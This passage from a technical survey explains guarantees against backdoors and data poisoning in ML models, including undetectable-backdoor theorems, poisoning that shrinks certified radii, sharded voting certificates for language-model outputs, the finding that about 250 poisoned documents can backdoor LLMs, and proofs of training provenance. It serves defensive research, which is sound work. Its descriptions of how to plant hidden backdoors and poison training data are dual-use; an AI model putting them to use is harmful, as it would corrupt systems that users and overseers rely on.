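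A bigger radius would not fix this. At a radius of 27.7, the threat set would also include pictures in which someone has replaced the number on the sign, and the answer should change for those pictures. The company could ask for a separate proof about yellow squares only if it knew that a yellow square was the trigger.

Randomized smoothing can even give the picture with the square its own certificate if the model still recognises the square in most of the noisy copies.

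Some backdoors need no trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate, but it always clears the people on a secret list. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing does not prevent this, because the trainer can corrupt the answers for a chosen input and everything near it with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Smoothing takes a majority vote over the model's answers on noisy copies of the input, and the vote is wrong because those copies all fall inside the corrupted region.

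### Poisoned data that shrinks the radius

An attacker who can change only the training data may target the certificates. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, altered training images of a single class and left the labels correct. They limited the alterations to 0.03 per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that a person would hardly notice them. They chose the alterations by solving two nested problems. The inner problem was to train a classifier on the poisoned data with a method designed for randomized smoothing, and the outer problem was to adjust the alterations to make the average certified radius of the chosen class as small as possible.

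They also worked out a one-dimensional case exactly, which shows why the attack works. Say one class clusters around 0 and the other around 10, and a linear classifier fitted by least squares puts the border halfway, at 5. A point at 0 then has a certified radius of 5. If the attacker shifts the first class's training points by 4, away from the other class, their average becomes −4 and the border moves to 3. Genuine examples of the first class still lie around 0, so their radius drops to 3.

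The table gives the results for ships in CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The average counts a misclassified image as having radius zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER (maximises the radius directly) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
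| SmoothAdv (trains on adversarial examples) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Mehra and colleagues tried 15 combinations of dataset, training method and noise level. The average radius fell in every one, by 25% to 89%, and fell by more than 30% in 11 of them. Poisoned data made for one training method also worked against the others. Mehra and colleagues did not attack ImageNet models because the nested optimisation would have taken too much computation.

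The certificates of the poisoned models are still true, but they cover smaller radii. A method known for producing robust models won't necessarily do so from any data. A buyer with clean pictures of ships would probably notice the damage in the first row of the table. It would be harder to notice for the digit 8 at σ = 0.5, where training on noisy images gave a certified accuracy of 99.2% with clean data and 90.7% with poisoned data, while the average radius fell by about half, from 1.48 to 0.73. Without a clean model for comparison, the buyer doesn't know what radius to expect.

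Robust training does prevent some data poisoning. Poisoned data optimised against ordinary training cut the target-class accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained that way from 92.7% to 0.4%, but the accuracy of a model trained robustly, on noisy images, fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The attack worked against robust training only when it took that training into account.

Later work extended the problem from smaller certificates to backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Schneider and colleagues that poisoned data can defeat randomized smoothing even if nobody has tampered with the training algorithm. Some methods, such as *FullCert* (2024), try to cover both training and inference with one proof.

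### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be impossible for a buyer to detect, however closely they inspect the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

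They compare such a model with the output of an honest training procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of model apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.)

Their most general theorem covers every training procedure, but only against tests that send inputs to the model and look at its answers. Like most of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Under this theorem, seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.

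Under another theorem, a dishonest trainer can tamper with a network without being detected, even by tests that read all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, and it assumes that certain lattice problems, the basis of much post-quantum cryptography, are hard. A similar result holds for ReLU networks of this type under a different hardness assumption.

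Suppose that the honest training procedure always produces robust models, but a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor. The trainer can then deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish that model from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness.

### Would a sound checker refuse the bad model?

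By definition, a sound verifier never certifies the backdoored model, and the theorems don't contradict this. The problem is what the verifier does with honestly trained models.

Suppose an efficient, sound verifier approved 60% of the honest models. Because it is sound, it would approve none of the backdoored ones, so anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart with an advantage of 60 percentage points. But the backdoor is undetectable, which means that no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. An efficient, sound verifier can therefore approve only a negligible share of the honest models, even if they are robust.

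The argument also works in reverse, which limits what the theorems imply for existing certificates. If an efficient, sound verifier certifies the models from some training procedure, then that procedure has no undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified distance. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66% cannot have a backdoor that works on every input by changing each value by at most 2/255, because then no input could have been certified. The same is true of certified Lipschitz networks, regardless of who chose their weights. These certificates don't rule out backdoors with larger triggers, such as the yellow square.

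Verifiers of this sort read the weights, so the theorem about tests that only query the model does not apply to them. The theorem that does apply is narrow, and its main construction has a further weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the trainer can find with it. The same attack must also work on the honestly trained networks, since otherwise it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. The honest networks are therefore not robust either, so the backdoored model in this construction does not pass for a robust one. The 2022 results leave open whether a bad deep network can pass for a robust one when the verifier reads its weights.

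Bogdanov and colleagues do prove a backdoor theorem for deep networks, but about a different kind of adversarial example. With the key, the trainer can take any input and produce a distant one to which the network gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair. Even a test with unlimited computing power can do only very slightly better than chance at telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. The theorem requires whole-number inputs and a first layer that compresses them with a fixed random matrix. The later layers' outputs must change neither much faster nor much slower than their inputs.

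A trainer could make a system miss something it should flag by training it to give the same output even when the input changes a lot. Robustness certificates don't rule this out, because they limit how much the output may change after a small change to the input but don't require it to change after a large one. The later layers of such a network can still obey a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much their output changes relative to a change in their input.

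All these theorems require a trainer who controls more than the labels in the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training that can install the rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn the rule, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover.

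This is good news for defenders, but they need labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. Recovering a rule from such examples is also a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem does not cover poisoned data whose inputs the attacker has optimised.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences clean a model without first testing it for a backdoor. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

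Training the model a little more may not disrupt the backdoor. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network, including a backdoored one, into a network of similar size that computes the same function and that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves unchanged.

Smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, does better. The same paper proves that smoothing removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, even if the trainer was malicious. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about tests that only query the model, because the guarantee applies to the averaged model, not the one the trainer delivered. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy, and a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger larger than the noise.

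In the 2024 work on oblivious defence, the user avoids querying the model on the suspicious input or anything near it. Suppose the correct answer to every question x is 3x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 101, so that numbers return to 0 after 100. The correct answer at x = 10 is 32, but the trainer has made the model return 0 there. The user picks a random number b, say 7, and queries the model at 10 + b and 10 + 2b, which are 17 and 24. The model returns 53 and 74. Since the correct answers lie on a straight line, the answer at 10 must be 2 × 53 − 74, which is 32.

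The trainer cannot prepare for this, because each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number other than 10. If the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. The user can repeat the procedure with new values of b and take the most common result.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to real-valued inputs. Choosing the points is harder here because each must look like an ordinary input while all of them lie on one line through the input of interest. If the truth is close to a linear function of n inputs, their basic method needs no new training examples, and the number of questions does not grow with n. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. To get answers within δ of the clean value, the user needs a model accurate to δ/20n on most inputs.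 A malicious trainer can still choose the answer within that margin of δ. They also have versions for polynomials and shallow decision trees.

The defence requires no trust in the trainer. Users can measure the model's average accuracy on a few clean examples, and the only security assumption is that the true relationship has the right structure. Outside mathematics that is a strong assumption. Nobody has shown that pictures of road signs have anything like that structure, and Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues instead model the problem as a game in which the attacker also chooses the true function, and find that defence is possible in only some cases.

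### Honest training without robustness

A model can also be trained without fault and still not be robust. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for networks that nobody had tampered with. Mehra and colleagues later trained one network design on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images. The average certified radius for ships was close to zero with standard training and about 0.5 when noise was added to the training images.

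A certified radius near zero means only that smoothing can prove almost nothing about the model, but attacks on ordinary networks have succeeded so often that the weakness is clearly real. A complete and accurate record of the standard training run would show clean data and no interference, yet an attacker could still change the network's answers by making changes to the input that are too small to see.

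## Guarantees against tampered training data

Many attackers can add examples to a training set without controlling the training itself, because developers collect text from public web pages and buy answers from contractors, and cannot check every item. To guard against such an attacker, a developer can try to prove that a model trained on any dataset D′ that differs from the actual dataset D in at most k examples would give the same answer to an input x as the model trained on D. A weaker guarantee requires only that no such model gives one particular harmful answer. Retraining on every D′ is infeasible, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to delete just ten examples from a set of 50,000. The proof therefore has to rely on how the model is built or on bounds on the training process.

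### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of any one training example. It divides the training set into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a shard based only on that example's content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one shard and at most one vote.

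Suppose 100 shard models classify a road sign, and 62 vote for "stop", 30 for "give way" and 8 for "no entry". At worst, each change to the data turns a "stop" vote into a "give way" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 15 changes, "stop" still wins by 47 to 45. A sixteenth ties the vote at 46 each, and the tie-break may favour "give way". The answer is therefore certified against up to k = 15 changes. In general, a certificate for k changes requires a gap of at least 2k + 1, which is 31 for k = 15, and the gap here is 32.

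The budget k counts insertions and deletions. Editing an example counts as one of each, because the edited version may join a different shard, so k = 15 covers only seven edited examples. The proof also holds only if training on the same shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each shard before training and fixing the random seed.

The developer doesn't need to know which part of the data is clean, because the theorem applies to any two datasets that differ in at most k examples, regardless of which one an attacker changed. If someone inserted 12 bad examples before the developer collected the data, deleting those 12 would recover the clean dataset. That is within the limit of 15, so models trained on the clean data would also have chosen "stop". But the developer has to assume that the attacker made no more than 15 changes, and can't confirm this from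 the vote.

The largest possible k is about half the number of shards, so using more shards raises it, but each model then learns from fewer examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
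|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, using more shards weakens the certificate, because models trained on only 200 or 50 photographs disagree too often. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn visual features from all the pictures, without labels, and use only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards, the vote is 89.0% accurate, and for half the images the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same even if the attacker changes 392 labels.

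*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true and the shard models learn from as few examples as any model can, voting over shards is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Why generated text breaks the older certificate

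A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the models trained on the shards vote on each token and add the winner to the prompt before voting on the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged. If poisoned data changes the third token, the models vote on the tenth with a different prompt, and the votes used to certify it no longer apply.

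Their remedy is to take the smallest certificate of all the tokens. If the first three tokens are safe against 15, 9 and 12 changes, the three together are safe against 9. With at most 9 changes, the first token stays the same, so the vote on the second token follows the same text as before and its certificate still applies. The same is true of the third token.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes. It suits a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate, where one wrong digit matters, but it is too strict for most text. Cleaning advice can begin with "To" instead of "You" without harming anyone, but it must not tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, which requires only that no poisoning within the budget can produce a specified harmful output.

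### Counting the votes a harmful word would need

Targeted Partition Aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm for validity, calculates how many votes an attacker must move to make a chosen token win. Suppose 100 shard models continue the words "dilute the bleach with", and 45 vote for "water", 40 for "cold" (as in "cold water") and 15 for "ammonia". Because "water" leads by only five votes, it is guaranteed to win only if at most two votes change (k = 2). But a switch to "cold" would be harmless, and an attacker would have to move 19 votes to make "ammonia" win, 12 from "water" and 7 from "cold".

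Comparing "ammonia" with the leader alone gives a gap of 30, and so a certificate for 14 changes. This is an underestimate, because an attacker who takes 15 votes from "water" still leaves "cold" in front with 40. The cheapest attack always takes votes from whichever token is leading at the time:

| Votes moved to "ammonia" | "water" | "cold" | "ammonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
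| 18 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 19 | 33 | 33 | 34 |

"Ammonia" first wins after 19 moves, so the certificate rules it out for k = 18. No other order takes fewer moves, since each move adds a vote to the target and removes one from a token that keeps it from winning.

To make the model write a whole harmful phrase, the attacker has to win the vote at every token in it, so blocking a single token would be enough to prevent the phrase. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest certificate along the phrase. This is more cautious than necessary, but the guarantee holds even if the model has already written the beginning of the phrase.

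The models can also vote on whole phrases. Each model generates, say, five tokens independently, and each distinct phrase counts as one candidate. For validity, this cuts the computation by a factor of five. Longer phrases save more computation but split the votes, because the same meaning can be worded in different ways.

### Certificates for tool calls and chat models

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. For the median test request, no other valid tool call could win with fewer than 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. This is nearly the maximum for 500 shards and means the models were almost unanimous. Each edited example counts as two changes, so 249 changes amount to about 124 edits. A certified answer can still be wrong. The vote picked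 the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, because the processor ran the 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors would cut the time to 0.3 seconds but cost correspondingly more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, because the models then shared all the earlier layers, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

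The certificates for chat models are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker trained three such models, of one to four billion parameters, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They used only 20 shards, so k could not exceed 9. The table shows the results for the smallest model, OLMo-1B. The two stability columns include a run-off between the two leading tokens, which raises the certificates, while the last column uses a plain vote.

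| Changes to the data | First token stable | Average length of the stable opening | Harmful first token ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.1 tokens | 100% |
| 5 | 96% | 3.7 tokens | 99% |
| 9 | 62% | 0.8 tokens | 55% |

For all three models, changing one training example is therefore guaranteed not to alter about the first eight tokens of the response. The first token is especially important because many attacks work by changing an opening "Sorry" to "Sure".

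Ghitu and Wicker also report validity above 90% at k = 9 for batches of 100 prompts. An attacker has to poison the data once for the whole batch, and the changes that work best for one prompt are rarely the best for another. The batch certificate limits how many of the 100 answers can go wrong but doesn't identify which ones. For an attack on a single prompt, the relevant guarantees are the individual certificates, which at k = 9 cover between 26% and 55% of prompts.

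They also tested the vote against a real attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack worked best on OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject, where it succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. On the largest model, with immigration as the subject, voting cut the rate from 40.5% to 2.9%. Voting lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons. No certificate covers this result, because 10% of the data is enough to reach every shard. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter training, since each shard model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

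### Bounding every weight that training could reach

Voting requires many models, but *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses only one. Alongside ordinary training, it calculates a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could take under any permitted tampering. After the last training step, it checks whether the answer to x is the same for all weights within these ranges. The check uses interval methods like those for altered inputs, except that the weights vary as well.

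A model with one weight w shows how this works and why the ranges grow. The model learns the average of ten labels, six of which are 1 and four 0. It starts at w = 0, and each training step moves w halfway to the average. An attacker may change one label to any value between 0 and 1, so the average lies between 0.5 and 0.7. After one step, w lies between 0.25 and 0.35. In the second step, w rises by at least half of 0.5 − 0.35, or 0.075, and at most half of 0.7 − 0.25, or 0.225. Adding the smallest rise to the smallest w, and the largest rise to the largest w, gives a range of 0.325 to 0.575.

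The true range is only 0.375 to 0.525, because a smaller w is further from the average and so moves more. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection, so after the third step the computed range is 0.475 wide, while the true one is 0.175 wide. In a real network, the method adds further error by assuming the worst k examples separately for each weight, although the worst examples for one weight are seldom the worst for another.

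The bounds are therefore most useful for short training with large batches. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a retinal scan classifier in batches of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. On handwritten digits with false labels, the method took seconds, while training 3,000 shard models took about 20 hours. However, the shard models had stronger certificates at every attack budget tested.

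Tighter bounds take longer to compute. For a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. An optimisation program that covered the whole training run reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the tampering, the training and the final test into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the exact worst case, which makes the method both sound and complete, but so far they have managed this only for small linear models. Both methods assume that the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, so the proofs don't cover an attacker who can influence either.

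### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy is a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much one record can affect the result, and the same limit applies to a poisoned record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

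P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ.

Let S be the set of models that give a certain harmful answer, and let δ be zero. Each changed example can multiply the probability that training produces a model in S by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and a probability of one in a thousand on clean data, ten changes can raise the probability to up to 0.27%, and fifty can raise it to up to 15%. At seventy changes, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer gives any guarantee. Unlike a vote count, this guarantee limits the probability that training produces a bad model but does not certify any particular trained model. A small ε also requires a lot of random noise in training. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, note that this noise can reduce accuracy on clean data and that the resulting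 certificates are often too conservative.

Guarantees against tampered data can also reduce the noise needed for privacy. A service can protect privacy by adding enough noise to each answer, rather than to the training, to hide the effect of any one person's record. For a yes-or-no classifier, the usual method assumes that one record could always flip the answer. Abstract Gradient Training, by Sosnin and colleagues, shows that if replacing n training examples provably cannot change an answer, the service can instead use a bound of e^(−βn), where β is at most ε/6. With ε = 2 and n = 15, the bound is 0.0067, compared with 1 under the usual assumption, so the answer needs far less noise. In the paper's experiments, accuracy stayed close to that of the noise-free model at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method could handle.

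Taheri and colleagues propose a different kind of certificate, which limits the loss of accuracy over a whole test set. They train a model on many poisoned versions of the data, then train a second network to separate the runs that end with acceptable accuracy from those that don't. A statistical theorem bounds the probability that the separation fails on a new run. But this bound applies only to runs drawn the same way as the sample, and a real attacker would look for the rare run that fails.

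### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

For large language models, the evidence on how much data an attacker would realistically need to tamper with comes from attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. When they inserted 250 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

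A budget stated as a percentage is therefore misleading. The 0.5% in the tool-calling experiment sounds generous, but it is 249 changes, and the nine changes certified for chat models are far fewer than the number that worked in pretraining. (The experiments differ in the stage of training and the behaviour attacked, so the comparison is rough.)

To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 shards and a unanimous vote. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each shard would hold about 520 million. By the rule Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. No one would accept such small models in place of the original. But the constant number of inserted documents helps the defender as datasets grow, because 501 shards remain enough and each shard holds more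 data. With 15 trillion tokens, each shard could support a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The certificates also rest on the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a shard model, whereas Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were too few. If each shard model took 250 documents to corrupt, an attacker would need about 63,000 to win 251 of the 501 votes. This figure is an unproven extrapolation from experiments.

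Attackers could insert more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. No certificate described here covers nearly that much tampering in pretraining. However, Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

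### Shared base models and hostile prompts

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 models in the tool-calling experiment started from the same pretrained model. If that model had contained a backdoor, every copy could have inherited it and voted for the same backdoored output, which would then have received the largest possible certificate. The proof also assumes that the developer trained the shard models as described, which a dishonest developer might not do.

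Ghitu and Wicker write that their method does not eliminate the threats of altered inputs, prompt-based attacks and triggered backdoors. Each certificate applies to one exact prompt. If an attacker adds a trigger phrase, the models have to vote again, and the new answer may have a much smaller certificate or none. Even a large certificate guarantees only that clean fine-tuning data would have produced the same answer. If a jailbreak works on all 500 cleanly trained models, they vote unanimously for the harmful answer, and its certificate covers 249 changes.

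## Guarantees that the declared training run took place

Training provenance is evidence of which data and procedure produced a given set of weights. Certificates against poisoning, such as those of Ghitu and Wicker, assume that the developer trained as described and that an outsider tampered with the data. With provenance, the trainer may be dishonest. A proof must show that applying the declared update rule to the declared data, starting from the declared initial weights, produces the weights the trainer delivered. It does not cover how the model answers.

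Trainers may lie about a training run for several reasons. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a company selling fine-tuning may skip part of a customer's data. A research group may train on the test questions to raise its score, and an insider may add a backdoor. Regulators can be misled too. The EU's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.

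An inspector could repeat the whole run and compare the weights, but this costs as much as the original training.

### Replaying a training log

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer keep a log of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), the examples used in each step, and settings such as the step size. An inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the logged weights. Different chips round numbers differently, so the inspector accepts any result within a small distance δ of the logged weights. To save work, the inspector repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because a fake log is likely to contain large jumps.

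Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work done by outside contractors. They argued that faking a log for an existing model takes at least as much computation as training it, because running gradient descent backwards is hard. They supported this with analysis and experiments but did not prove that every forgery takes a lot of computation.

Researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original proof-of-learning proposal, traced the problem to two weaknesses. The tolerance δ lets some false steps pass as rounding noise, and a trainer who can predict which updates the inspector will repeat can cheat on the others. Choosing the updates at random would help with the second weakness, but Fang and colleagues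 concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how noise affects training. They considered commitments a promising direction. A trainer commits to a file by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file, and cannot replace the file later without being caught.

### Proving every step with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version for training, which proves that running the whole procedure from a committed dataset and a random seed produces the final model. The checker sees neither the data nor the weights, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

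Random tests make it possible to check a long computation without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4) times B = (5 6; 7 8) equals C = (19 22; 43 50),

where semicolons separate the rows. The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and computes B times r, which is (17, 23), and then A times that, which is (63, 143). C times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the 22 in C had been 23, the first number would have been 65. For large matrices this test takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and repeating it with new random vectors makes a mistake very unlikely to escape. Proofs for neural networks use a more elaborate protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of random questions. For functions such as exponentials, they prove that each value appears in a table of correct ones.

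Checking is therefore fast, but producing the proof is slow. AI chips are built for 8- and 16-bit numbers, while the proofs use exact arithmetic modulo a large prime, with numbers of up to about 256 bits. To prove a single answer, the prover also has to account for every value the network computes between input and output. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and the update itself. A full run repeats these steps thousands or millions of times.

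In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced proofs for single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. The table compares their largest model with two other systems, zkLLM and Kaizen. The zkLLM figure comes from Xia and colleagues, and the Kaizen figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is rough because the hardware and settings differ.

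| Computation proved | Network | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 803 s |
| One LoRA step on one example (zkLoRA) | 13 billion parameters | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |
| One step of full training (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |

At zkLoRA's rate, proving 1,000 training steps would take more than nine days, while running them would take about four minutes. Checking the proof of one step takes less than four seconds.

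In 2025, the largest model with a proof of its training steps had 13 billion parameters, and the November 2026 review by Xia and colleagues lists nothing larger. Proofs of single answers have advanced further. The review includes a system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step but does not give the size of the model. Its method combines the proofs of all steps into one, which also covers a list of data sources and licences, with a quota for each source.

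All these systems prove a version of the training that uses whole-number arithmetic. Graphics processors use floating-point numbers and round differently, so a proof does not describe the computation that ordinary training software runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable for training, where the aim is to prove what the processors did. They also cite an estimate that proving a frontier run with existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training.

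Their alternative is to commit to intermediate results during training, record the traffic between machines with a device the auditor controls, and prove only randomly chosen operations, in the original floating-point arithmetic. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the trainer's costs and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built it yet, and they list thirteen open problems.

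Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving the finished model's score instead. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations that the prototype covers takes 131 seconds, however long the training took. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof gives no evidence about which data or procedure produced the weights. A model with a backdoor can get a good score with a valid proof if the auditor's text does not contain the trigger.

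### Recording every update and replaying a few

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine commitments with random replay. Their program runs next to the training on the trainer's own machines and writes a record called a tape. The tape begins with hashes of the starting weights and the declared update rule. At each update, the program does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data and the optimizer state. The optimizer state is what the training algorithm remembers from earlier steps, such as running averages. By altering it, a trainer could steer later updates without touching the weights or the data.
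2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from these fingerprints and the tape so far. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the update.
4. In a replay, it applies the declared rule to the same inputs. It then compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the trainer's results.
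5. It signs the records and links them to the earlier ones by a hash. Each signing key works only once, so the trainer cannot rewrite the tape later.

The trainer must commit to the result of an update before learning whether the program will replay that update. This removes the predictability that made proof-of-learning easy to cheat. The program also limits the size of the update rule, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared training data in it.

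Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a much smaller set of weighted sums. Suppose a row has four weights and the program records two sums, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ and w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + 4w₄. Any change that leaves both sums the same must alter at least three weights, for example by adding 1 to w₁, subtracting 2 from w₂ and adding 1 to w₃. In general, with l sums for each row, a change that leaves them all the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. The more weights it alters, the more likely the comparison of one random weight in step 4 is to catch it.

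The data fingerprint covers every sequence of tokens of a certain length, so anyone with a passage of text can check whether it was in the training data. For instance, they can confirm that a model did not train on the test questions. The check finds only exact copies, not paraphrases.

### How many false steps can escape

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes. Their soundness theorem limits the chance that a dishonest run passes. If each false update escapes detection with probability at most ε, a tape with at least k false updates passes with probability at most εᵏ.

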